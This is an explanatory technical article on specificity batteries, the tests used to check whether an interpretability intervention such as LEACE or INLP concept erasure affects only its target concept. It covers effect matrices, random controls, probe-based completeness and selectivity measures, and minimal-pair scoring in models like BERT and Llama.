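# Behavioural specificity batteries: testing whether an interpretability intervention affects only the intended concept

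## What a specificity battery tests

A specificity battery is a set of tests that researchers run on a language model after altering its internal activity. Such alterations are a standard tool of interpretability, the study of how these models work internally. For example, researchers might remove the concept of negation and see what the model can no longer do. If it then fails at tasks involving negation, they can conclude that it had been using the concept for those tasks, provided the removal did little other damage. The battery checks for other damage by testing the altered model both on tasks that need the concept and on tasks that do not.

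Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, ran a small battery of this kind on BERT-base, a 12-layer language model from 2018 that is tiny by current standards. One of the five tasks was to infer whether one sentence follows from another when the answer depends on negation. Accuracy on this task fell from 59% to 45.7% after Billa removed negation at layer 6.

BERT may have used negation at that point to do the task, or the intervention may have damaged the model in general, so that this task suffered along with many others. A 13-point fall fits both explanations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property from a model's representations to find out whether the model uses it. They noted at the outset that any modification may lower performance, whether or not it removes information that the task needs.

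It matters outside the laboratory whether an intervention affected only the intended concept or damaged the model more generally. Claims about what a model uses to make a decision are causal, and general damage can change the decision even if the model never used the concept. The distinction also matters when trying to remove a dangerous capability, because a model that later fails a test of that capability may have lost only the ability to take the test.

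### Concepts, interventions and tasks

A language model represents each word or word fragment of its input as a vector, a long list of numbers that each layer of the network revises. These vectors, called the model's activations, have 768 entries each in BERT-base, so each is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. For example, sentences with a negation sit further along the negation direction than sentences without one. If one direction is not enough, the concept may occupy a subspace spanned by several directions. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" for any such subspace and treats its meaning to a human as a separate, empirical question.

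Researchers commonly find the direction with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect the concept from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In Elazar and colleagues' experiments, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information left BERT's accuracy at predicting words unchanged at 94%. The same can be true of negation. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) reviews earlier work in which probes detect negation in the vectors of nearby words, as well as studies in which the models' predictions hardly respond to it.

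So one has to intervene by deliberately changing the model's activations or weights, then see how its behaviour changes. An ablation removes a direction in the activations or a part of the network by setting it to zero or to an average. The usual parts are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word's vector separately and contain thousands of neurons. Concept erasure changes the activations so that a stated class of classifier, usually linear, can no longer detect the concept in them. Billa used LEACE, an erasure method that in this case removes a single direction. A control intervention is a change of the same size or kind that doesn't target the concept, such as removing a random direction.

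A specificity battery contains target tasks, which require the concept, and control tasks, which don't. Removing the concept should harm performance on the target tasks, and the resulting change is the on-target effect. Any change in performance on the control tasks is an off-target effect. Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes performance on the target tasks without affecting performance on the control tasks. It is also called selectivity or surgicality in some papers.

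Many batteries build their tasks from minimal pairs, two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) pairs prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" with the same words plus "not", and checks which of two candidate answers the model prefers in each. Grammatical agreement could serve as a control task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tests it by contrasting "the key is" with "the keys are".

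### Reading an effect matrix

Results for several concepts and tasks fit into an effect matrix, with one row per removed concept and one column per task. In the invented example here, each number is a change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the last row is a control intervention.

| Removed from the model | Negation task | Agreement task | Tense task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | −24 | −1 | −2 |
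| Grammatical number | 0 | −31 | −1 |
| Tense | −2 | −3 | −19 |
| A random direction | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The on-target effects, on the diagonal, show an average fall of about 25 points, while the six off-target cells for the three concepts average 1.5. The negation row shows whether removing negation spared the other tasks. The negation column shows whether the negation task's score falls more when negation is removed than when another concept is; the score of a fragile task would fall in every row. When removing either of two concepts harms its own task but spares the other's, psychologists call the result a double dissociation.

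Real matrices can come close to this. Han and colleagues made one from 46 tasks on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they disrupted the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most to it, then tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, such as language or social reasoning, and by 2.5% when they came from different domains.

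General damage would look like this:

| Removed from the model | Negation task | Agreement task | Tense task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | −26 | −22 | −29 |
| Grammatical number | −21 | −33 | −27 |
| Tense | −24 | −25 | −30 |
| A random direction | −23 | −24 | −26 |

The top-left cell barely changes, so a researcher who removed only negation and tested only the negation task would see −24 in one case and −26 in the other, and could not tell the tables apart. The bottom row shows the damage as clearly as the off-target cells do, and it has a counterpart in practice. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) erased grammatical relations from BERT with INLP, an older method that removes hundreds of directions. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 9%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered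 it to 5%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT used grammatical relations. With LEACE, accuracy fell to 87% after the targeted removal and stayed at 94% after the random one.

A hub is a component that many computations pass through, so removing it harms almost everything. *Criterion I3 — Specificity*, an online guide to testing interpretability claims, warns that such a component can look necessary for a behaviour that it does not specifically implement. Suppose that someone mistakes a hub for the component that implements negation and ablates it. The negation row of the first table would then read −38, −41, −35, and the other rows would stay the same. Only the control tasks would reveal the mistake, because their scores would fall about as much as the negation score. The control intervention would not reveal it, because removing a random part of the same size would still do no harm.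 The negation column would not reveal it either, because it would still show a fall of 38 points beside falls of 2 at most.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits (sets of components that appear responsible for a task) for six tasks ranging from addition to science questions. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating a random set of components of the same size and make-up. But when the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its score by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit, under one of the two extraction methods. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of those were MLP blocks. The model needs these components, but because all six circuits share them, their importance for addition reveals little about how the model adds.

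Whether a battery reveals a hub also depends on its control tasks. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) zeroed five heads that their search had tied to mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B. This lowered the model's score by 41 points on a set of school maths problems but by only 1 point on general benchmarks, which is a specific effect. Removing one head in the second layer of the same model lowered its scores by 81 points in maths, 63 in programming and 38 on the general benchmarks, but did not lower its average score on rhyming and swearing. A battery with only rhyming and swearing as control tasks would have made this hub look like a maths head.

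In the smaller Llama 3.2 models, Bair and colleagues found a single attention head whose removal lowers scores to chance on both a test of hazardous knowledge and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while scores on other language benchmarks hold up. The head seems to serve the format of the questions more than their dangerous content, so ablating it to make a model safer would remove the wrong thing. In a more extreme case, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three of the 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model makes it collapse completely.

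### Three questions under one name

Papers often use "specificity" to cover three questions: whether behaviour on the target task changed, whether behaviour on the control tasks stayed the same, and whether the representation is otherwise intact. An intervention can pass one of these tests and fail another, and each failure means something different.

If the target task did not change, the model may not use the concept there, as with BERT and the phrase boundaries, which can be an interesting finding about the model. But the erasure may also have been incomplete, or the check may have been inconclusive because it could not have detected any effect. This often happens when a score is at a floor, so close to chance or zero that it has little room to fall. A score at a ceiling, near the maximum, can also make a measure less sensitive to change.

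Billa's negation task has this problem. The 13-point fall occurred only at layer 6. Averaged over the deeper layers, accuracy rose afterwards, apparently because at some layers the erasure also removed similarities between sentences that had misled the model. Billa counts the task among the battery's failed checks. Because the task ranks pairs, guessing should score about 50%, so the intact model's 59% is already close to chance. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* also finds BERT-base mostly insensitive to negation. The evidence that BERT used negation here is therefore weak, even before considering a control task.

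A newer model would not necessarily fix this. Zhou and colleagues tested six open models, which chose the right answer for 92 to 97% of affirmative prompts but only 45 to 58% of negated ones. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models give the same answer when a question is negated in 37 to 71% of cases. For example, a model may name Madrid when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain.

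If scores on the control tasks also fell, the problem is the intervention. The model may well use the concept, but the drop on the target task is no longer evidence that it does. The remedy is a narrower intervention, whereas a floor effect would call for a better task. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) distinguishes these outcomes with separate predictions, any one of which can fail while the others hold. The study ablates units that respond to theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people think. It predicts that scores on theory-of-mind tasks will fall, that they will fall further than under a control ablation, and that scores on basic language benchmarks will not fall.

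A single combined score doesn't show whether an intervention failed to change its target or changed other things as well. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that locate facts inside a model, tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity and leave the rest alone. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of making a model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. As *HyperDAS* (2025) summarises the scoring, Cause is the share of interventions that change the targeted attribute, Iso is the share that leave an untargeted attribute unchanged, and the Disentangle score is their average. An intervention that does nothing gets zero on Cause and full marks on Iso, so its Disentangle score is a half. In an ablation study scored the same way, where performance on the target task only has to fall, an ablation that broke the whole model would also score a half,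 with full marks on Cause and zero on Iso.

An intervention that does nothing can still score perfectly on control tasks. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) calculates the score for doing nothing on a task in which GPT-2 must pick the right one of two names. The score is 33.3% for a variable whose change should alter the answer, and 100% for one whose change should leave the answer alone. Perfect results on control tasks are therefore meaningful only if the intervention also has a real effect on the target.

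The health question is whether the intervention caused damage that may not show up in either sort of task. Researchers check for this by examining the activations directly or by measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text. Billa compares activations before and after erasure by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and sets a minimum of 0.95. Erasing entailment at layer 3 gave a similarity of 0.941, slightly below that minimum. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also measure the rank of the activation matrix, which drops as an intervention confines the activations to fewer dimensions.

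*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) shows that task scores can miss severe damage to a model. Setting a handful of parameters in OLMo-7B to zero raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 9.59 to 42,024. Its accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 73.3% to 60.5%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. A model only has to rank four fixed answers to pass such a test, and it can still do that after largely losing the ability to predict text.

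## Removing a concept: what theory guarantees and how the removal is checked

A battery measures how removing a concept changes a model's behaviour. To interpret the result, researchers also need to know whether the concept is gone from the activations and what else was removed with it. For some erasure methods, they can prove part of this in advance. They check the rest with probes and control interventions, both of which can give misleading results.

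### INLP: one direction after another

INLP (iterative nullspace projection) starts from a set of activations with labels for the concept, such as "negated" and "not negated". A linear classifier learns to predict the label. In effect, it measures how far each activation lies along some direction w, a vector of length 1. INLP then subtracts that component from every activation h:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

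The classifier now gets the same value for every input, so it can no longer tell the labels apart. But a new classifier trained on h′ may find another direction that predicts the label. INLP removes that direction too and repeats the process until new classifiers do no better than guessing. Elazar and colleagues stopped once accuracy was within one point of that achieved by always choosing the most common label.

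Each round of INLP removes up to one direction for each value of the concept, so the total can be large. To erase 41 grammatical relations from BERT, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space. Removing hundreds of directions can still leave some of the concept behind. The *LEACE* paper (2023) reports an INLP run on 18 parts of speech in which 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common label.

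### LEACE: one calculation

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces the loop with a single calculation based on a fact about averages. If sentences with and without negation have the same average activation, any linear classifier gives the two groups the same average score. The penalties used to train such classifiers are convex, so letting the scores vary around their average never lowers the expected penalty. No linear classifier can therefore do better than one that gives every sentence the same score.

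The converse also holds. If no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, the group averages must be equal or, equivalently, the concept label must have zero covariance with every entry of the activation vector. This property is called linear guardedness. To "beat" a constant guess here means to have a lower expected loss under some convex loss function, which is different from having higher accuracy.

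Many changes to the activations would make the averages equal. LEACE makes the one with the smallest mean squared distance from the original activations:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here x is an activation and μ the average activation. W "whitens" the data, mixing and rescaling the entries until they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P keeps only the part that covaries with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result from x. For a concept with two values, and activations whose covariance matrix Σ has an inverse, the formula reduces to

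r(x) = x − s c, with s = cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) / (cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c)

where c lists the covariances between the concept and each entry of x. So LEACE estimates the concept from x as well as a linear formula can, then moves x along c in proportion to the estimate. This takes one direction for a concept with two values and 17 for the 18 parts of speech, where INLP needed 360 and did not finish.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and a neural network is not linear. It also covers only one layer, so later layers may rebuild the concept from other words in the sentence or from nonlinear traces. It holds exactly only for the data used to compute the averages. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased grammatical relations from BERT with LEACE, a new linear probe still reached 14% accuracy, against 11% from always guessing the most common label. The gap may arise because the probe was tested on data not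 used to fit the eraser.

To deal with later layers, *LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in order and fits each eraser to activations already changed by the earlier ones. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Another eraser, SAL, also achieves linear guardedness but does not account for correlations between the entries of the activations, and it raised the error to 3.24. A researcher using only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. Linear guardedness does not guarantee that other concepts are unaffected.

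### A correlated concept changes too

A small example shows what LEACE does to a concept other than its target. Two labels, a and b, are each +1 half the time and −1 half the time. They agree in three quarters of cases, so their correlation is 0.5. For instance, a could stand for negation and b for negative sentiment. The toy activation is the vector x = (a, b).

To erase a, LEACE needs the covariances of a with the two entries, which are c = (1, 0.5). The best linear estimate of a is the first entry itself, so s = x₁ and

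r(x) = x − (1, 0.5) x₁ = (0, x₂ − 0.5 x₁)

The first entry disappears, and the second one changes as follows.

| a | b | Share of cases | Second entry before | Second entry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 37.5% | +1 | +0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 37.5% | −1 | −0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 12.5% | −1 | −1.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 12.5% | +1 | +1.5 |

The second entry now averages zero both when a is +1 and when a is −1, as the guarantee requires, but its covariance with b has fallen from 1 to 0.75. Its sign still matches b every time, so a probe for b would be 100% accurate and show no damage. However, its margin (distance from zero) has shrunk to 0.5 where the labels agree and grown to 1.5 where they differ. If the next layer responds only to values above 0.8 or below −0.8, it will not respond to b in the three quarters of cases where the labels agree.

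LEACE had to change the second entry as well as the first, because a new probe could otherwise have used b to predict a. So even an ideal erasure alters a correlated concept, and performance on a control task that depends on such a concept may drop even though the erasure worked as intended.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces SPLINCE, which keeps linear guardedness and also preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label. In the example, SPLINCE would stretch the second entry by a third, which restores its covariance with b to 1. The margins would still be uneven, at 0.67 and 2. SPLINCE also requires the user to name the label to protect beforehand.

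The same four rows show how much of a survives. As the second entry increases from −1.5 to +1.5, a takes the values +1, −1, +1, −1. A nonlinear classifier can learn that pattern and recover a without error. Even the simple rule "guess +1 if the second entry is positive" is right about a in 75% of cases, since the entry's sign is b. But its mistakes fall on the values furthest from zero, and a convex loss penalises them enough to cancel the gain. A linear probe trained in the usual way would therefore learn to make the same guess every time.

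*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes that some linear scores can still be useful for ranking when the averages are equal. It calls LEACE's guarantee global because the guarantee does not hold separately within each value of a task label. For example, among cases with b = +1, the second entry is 0.5 when a is +1 and 1.5 when a is −1, so a linear classifier trained on those cases alone would perfectly predict the value of a.

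*LEACE* reports a similar result on real data, after erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and using them to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while a measure of how differently the classifier treated men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the classifier was retrained on the erased representations, it recovered some accuracy, but the gap between men and women rose again to 0.158.

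Statistically independent concepts can also interfere if their directions in the activations overlap. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if two directions of length 1 have cosine similarity ρ, projecting out one reduces the squared length of the other to 1 − ρ², which is 75% of its original value at ρ = 0.5 and 19% at ρ = 0.9. A different linear map can remove one direction and keep the other intact, but it must amplify some activations. The amplification factor is 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and grows without limit as the directions approach each other.

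### The controls of amnesic probing

In their amnesic probing experiments, Elazar and colleagues paired each removal with two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, and the targeted removal counts as evidence only if it lowers performance more. The second restores the information by adding a short vector that encodes the correct label alongside each word's activation, then fine-tuning the subsequent layers. If performance recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop.

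For coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, both controls suggested that the removal was specific. Removing the concept lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%, while random removal lowered it only to 90%, and restoring the labels raised it to 97%. For grammatical relations, accuracy fell to 7% after the targeted removal and 12% after the random one. Restoring the labels raised it only to 74%, so the removal had evidently deleted other information too.

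Recovery does not prove that the intervention removed only the intended concept. Fine-tuning with correct labels added 3 to 4 points even to the original model, so returning to 94% would not be a full recovery. Elazar and colleagues point out that an intervention may also remove unrelated properties whose loss the model can make up for once it has the label.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated these experiments with INLP, LEACE and mean projection. For each label, mean projection computes the difference between the average activation of words with that label and the average activation of all other words. It then removes all of these directions at once. The table shows BERT's word prediction accuracy in per cent after each removal, with the accuracy after removing an equal number of random directions in brackets. The intact model scores 94%.

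| Method | Grammatical relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 9 (5) | 15 (5) | 73 (90) |
| Mean projection | 79 (94) | 65 (94) | 87 (94) |
| LEACE | 87 (94) | 71 (94) | 90 (94) |

Random removal lowered performance more than INLP did in two of the three cases, but never more than mean projection or LEACE did. Giving the labels back also restored more accuracy after the two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE. For grammatical relations, accuracy returned to about 97% after either of them and to 87% after INLP.

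In one of these cells, fine parts of speech, the conclusion depended on when INLP stopped. Elazar and colleagues removed 585 directions and found 12% accuracy after the targeted removal, compared with 56% for the random control. They concluded that BERT uses this information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran INLP for longer on the same model and had to remove 765 directions. This left so little of the space that the random control fell to 5%, below the targeted removal, so the comparison no longer supported that conclusion.

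The removal method also affects the size and location of the measured effect. Coarse part-of-speech information seems to account for 32 points of BERT's accuracy in the original INLP experiment, but only 4 under LEACE. When *LEACE* compares the two methods layer by layer, INLP does the most harm at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. An INLP result that seems to show where a model uses a concept may therefore reflect where removing hundreds of dimensions harms the model most.

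### Measuring a removal with probes

Probes can measure how an intervention changed the activations before anyone looks at behaviour. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) do this with validation probes. They train these on data not used for the probes that guide the intervention, and balance it so that the two properties under study are independent. Otherwise a probe for one property might partly rely on the other.

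Completeness measures how thoroughly the intervention changed the target. For the removal of a concept with k values, the ideal is a validation probe that gives each value the same probability:

C = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(probe's answer after, equal probabilities)

where δ is the total variation distance, which for a concept with two values is just the difference in the probability of either one. Selectivity measures how little the probe's answer about another property moved:

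S = 1 − δ(answer after, answer before) / m

where m is the largest distance that was possible. Suppose that a probe for number says "singular" with probability 0.8 after the removal. The distance from an even split is 0.3, so C = 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If a probe for another property went from 0.9 to 0.7, then S = 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of C and S, 2CS / (C + S), which is 0.53 here. It is low for an intervention that does nothing, unlike a plain average such as the Disentangle score.

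Canby and colleagues applied this to BERT's choice of singular or plural verbs. The target was the number of the subject, and the property to preserve was the number of another noun that stood just before the verb. They tested removal methods alongside counterfactual methods, which switch a singular subject to plural or the reverse. For the latter, completeness is one minus the distance from the intended answer. These are the scores in the final layer, at each method's most reliable setting:

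| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | removes number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes number, by optimisation | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | switches number, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | switches number, nonlinearly | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

No method did well on both measures at every layer. Nonlinear switching was the most reliable up to layer 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable from layer 10 on. More reliable interventions generally had larger effects on the model's choice of verb, which suggests that the scores measure something that matters for behaviour.

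The low completeness of the removal methods is harder to interpret. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, so the classifiers had clearly found the right directions. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is the idea of removal itself. English has no sentence whose subject lacks number, so the probes were never trained on activations like the ones that removal produces. But the measure may be partly at fault. If a probe labelled every erased sentence "singular" with full confidence, its output would contain no information about number, yet completeness would still be zero. A new probe trained on the erased activations would be a fairer test of how much information about number remains.

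In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) use such fresh probes to compare erasers under the same limit on damage to a control concept. When erasing gender, for example, the control concept is profession. Accuracy on the control concept may fall by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 points. They measure leakage as the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe for the erased concept, minus the accuracy of guessing the most common label. An eraser that works in many steps can stop at whichever step leaks least within the limit. Some erasers exceed the limit at every step, so Avitan and colleagues also report coverage, the number of settings in which a method has any result. Without coverage, low leakage in a few easy settings would look like success.

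They tested three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety) in 13 language models, 39 settings in all. LEACE stayed within even the 1-point budget in 38 of them, but left 18 to 19 points of leakage on average. A good deal of information was therefore still recoverable despite linear guardedness, as in the example with a and b.

MANCE, their own eraser, follows a nonlinear probe but restricts each step to directions in which nearby natural activations already vary. This is meant to reduce harm to other concepts by staying close to activations the model really produces. The strongest version applies LEACE first. With a 1-point budget, it left under 2 points of leakage in the 33 settings it covered, and with a 3-point budget, it left almost none in 37 settings. Without the restriction, but with the same average step size, the eraser stayed within budget in only 20 to 33 settings and left 6 to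 10 points of leakage. They chose the best step on the same test data that gave the reported scores, which favours methods with many steps over LEACE, which has only one. However, this is unlikely to explain a gap of 17 points.

All these measures examine only the activations. A newly trained probe can adapt to whatever the eraser did, while the model's later layers stay fixed. In the example, a probe for b adjusts to the shrunken margins without losing accuracy, but a fixed layer with a threshold of 0.8 fails. Conversely, a nonlinear probe can recover traces of a concept that the model cannot use. Probes also check only the concepts that researchers list. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their control concepts, and *LEACE* lists behavioural tests of narrower concepts as future work. A battery of tasks addresses these limits by testing the model's behaviour directly.

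### When a random control is too weak

A random control is easy to beat when the intervention is small. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction has an expected squared overlap of 1/d with any given direction, or 0.13% in BERT, so removing a few dozen random directions from BERT does almost nothing. This partly explains why LEACE always beat random directions in Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' table.

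Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) found in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* that erasing features a task depends on can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Their models decided whether one sentence follows from another after a noun is swapped for a broader or narrower one. The task was designed so that the answer depends on how the two nouns are related and whether the context reverses the inference, as negation does. Erasing both features with INLP should therefore have greatly reduced accuracy, but one RoBERTa model scored 79.8% before and 80.1% after. When they erased information about the correct answer itself, accuracy still fell by only 1.6 points. Only one of the five models had a large drop from this second erasure, losing 16.5 points.

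They suspect that the activations hold the same information many times over, and that INLP removes too few directions when a concept has only two or three values. Removing a few random directions also had no effect, so the control could not show whether the model did not use the feature or the removal was ineffective. The same doubt applies to Elazar and colleagues' finding that BERT seemed not to use phrase boundaries, because they removed at most 36 directions in those experiments.

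Rozanova and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, which keeps only the directions that the probes found and deletes everything else. The control keeps randomly chosen directions instead, and its results varied widely between draws. With as few as three random directions, a model could match its full accuracy or fall far below it. They warn that someone using a single random baseline could declare a feature irrelevant by chance. Results for randomly chosen attention heads can vary just as much. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) found that ten random draws of five heads changed one model's accuracy by between −73 and +1 points.

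The ratio of a concept direction's effect to a random direction's effect can be a misleading measure of specificity. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, removed concept directions from 29 models and measured how far apart sentences with and without the concept remained in the final layer. Removing the concept's direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, and removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. The median ratio between the two was 2,552. Henry does not treat this ratio as an effect size, because the random effect shrinks roughly as 1/d, where d is the width of the activations. Across the 29 models, the ratio about doubled with each doubling of width. A wide model would therefore appear to have a more specific concept direction than a narrow one even if removing that direction reduced the separation equally in both.

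If the random effect is exactly zero, the ratio is infinite. Xu reports an "infinite" ratio for a drop of 69 points, but a drop of 1 point would have given the same ratio. Reporting both effects in points, with the spread over many random draws, is safer.

Henry prefers to count how often the concept direction beats every random direction, because that count does not depend on width. The concept direction did so in all 472 combinations of concept and model in the comparison, which excluded another 21 where removing it had not reduced separation at all. With ten random draws, though, the smallest possible p-value for a single combination is 1/11, or about 0.09, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws. His measure is also of separation in the activations, and he has not yet run the behavioural version of the experiment.

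A stronger control matches the size of the removal as well as the number of directions. Billa's BERT battery used random erasures with the same energy as the real ones. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, chose random directions along which the variance of the activations was within 20% of the variance along the probe's direction. Removing these random directions eliminated at most 0.4% of the accuracy above chance. So where removing the probe's direction did serious damage, the amount of variance removed could not explain it. In one pretrained model, removing the probe's direction did no damage, but Jiang does not count this as evidence because that direction carried no more variance than a random one.

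### Refitting the probe

Jiang mainly argues against the common shortcut of training a probe, projecting out its one direction, and treating the change in the model's accuracy as a sign of whether the model needs the concept. This can mislead because the projection may not remove the concept. For example, an activation h = (y, y) contains a label y twice, and the probe may read only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy without loss. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second, although y is still in the activation either way.

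Small networks trained on formal tasks showed both patterns. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, removing the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by nearly a third, but a refitted probe was still 100% accurate. On two other tasks, one of which was to say whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, the same kind of removal reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Refitted probes recovered there too, and 58 of 60 runs ended within 0.02 of their original probe accuracy.

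When Jiang kept removing directions with INLP, accuracy above chance fell by 78 to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of network and task where removing single directions had done little. In those nine, removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by at most 4%. On the bracket task, INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in a layer with 128 dimensions. That comparison was uninformative because removing 100 random directions from the transformer also lowered accuracy above chance by 59%. With 32 directions, targeted removal lowered it by 83% and random removal by 4%.

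The problem comes from taking the direction from a probe. Removing a single direction can be enough if it is chosen differently. LEACE uses the covariances of y with both coordinates, so it would turn (y, y) into (0, 0) in one step. After LEACE, the nonlinear probe is the one that needs refitting, as the leakage in *MANCE* shows.

Jiang says that without a successful refit check, neither a large drop nor a small one shows whether the model needed the concept. This seems right for small drops. A large drop still supports the narrower claim that the model relied on the particular direction removed, provided that removing matched random directions did no harm.

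The check can also be too strict, because a refitted probe may find a copy of the concept that the model never uses. Canby and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier critics of erasure, who showed that a model can recover a removed property after further training. The relevant question for interpretation is whether the model already uses the property without that training.

A null result becomes informative once the refitted probe fails. In the small networks, Jiang found such a result only once, in a run on the odd-or-even task. Removing 23 directions brought a new linear probe down to 51.4%, with chance at 50%, and the network solved the task as well as before, so it evidently did not need the answer in linear form at that layer. In the larger pretrained models, the refitted probe failed in only 4 of 16 cases, even when INLP removed 256 directions. Jiang therefore treats the damage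 measured there as a lower bound on the damage from complete removal.

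## Batteries built from minimal pairs

The two inputs in a minimal pair differ in only one respect, which makes it easier to trace a change in a model's behaviour to one concept. A battery of minimal pairs measures how differently the model treats the two inputs before and after the intervention. Researchers compare the probabilities of the two whole sentences, the probabilities at one critical word, or the model's representations of the two inputs.

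### Scoring a pair

A model that reads from left to right gives each token (a word or word fragment) a probability based on the tokens before it. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log probability of a sentence s:

LP(s) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The model gets the pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher LP, and the difference between the two is the margin. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, give the example of "Victoria finds this book" and the ungrammatical "Victoria finds these book". The first two words contribute equally to both sentences, which leaves

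margin = [log p(this) − log p(these)] + [log p(book | this) − log p(book | these)]

where every probability also depends on "Victoria finds".

Only the second bracket reflects agreement between "this" and "book". The first reflects how often each word follows "finds", which can be enough for the model to get the item right. Suppose an intervention destroys agreement, so that "book" is equally likely after either word, but "this" is still twice as likely as "these" after "finds". The correct sentence then has the higher log probability by log 2, or about 0.7. Adding the mirror image, "Victoria finds these books" against "Victoria finds this books", fixes this problem. The higher probability of "this" now favours the wrong sentence, so the damaged model gets one of the two items right and scores 50%.

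BERT reads in both directions, so it has no left-to-right probabilities to add up. Researchers instead hide each token in turn and add up the log probabilities that BERT gives the hidden tokens, a score known as pseudo-log-likelihood. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) used this score in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* for the bidirectional models among the 32 they tested.

Scoring by a critical word looks at only one position. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* quotes a typical item, in which the model completes "A robin is a …" and "A robin is not a …". One possible score is

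log p(bird | A robin is a) − log p(bird | A robin is not a)

A model that ignores negation scores about zero. The same word appears in both terms, so a general preference for common words largely cancels out. It does not cancel if the researcher compares two candidate words in one context, as in Zhou and colleagues' amphibian prompts, because one candidate may be more common than the other. Negation also makes the right answer hard to define. Thousands of words can truthfully follow "A robin is not a", so the item can only test whether "bird" becomes less likely.

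The third method compares the model's activations rather than its outputs. A researcher runs the model on both inputs, such as "The soup was warm" and "The soup was not warm", and measures the distance between their activations at some layer. If erasing the negation direction reduces this distance, that direction helped to keep the pair apart. Billa reports the relative collapse, Δ_C, which is the fall in distance as a share of the original distance. If the distance falls from 10 to 9, Δ_C is 0.1.

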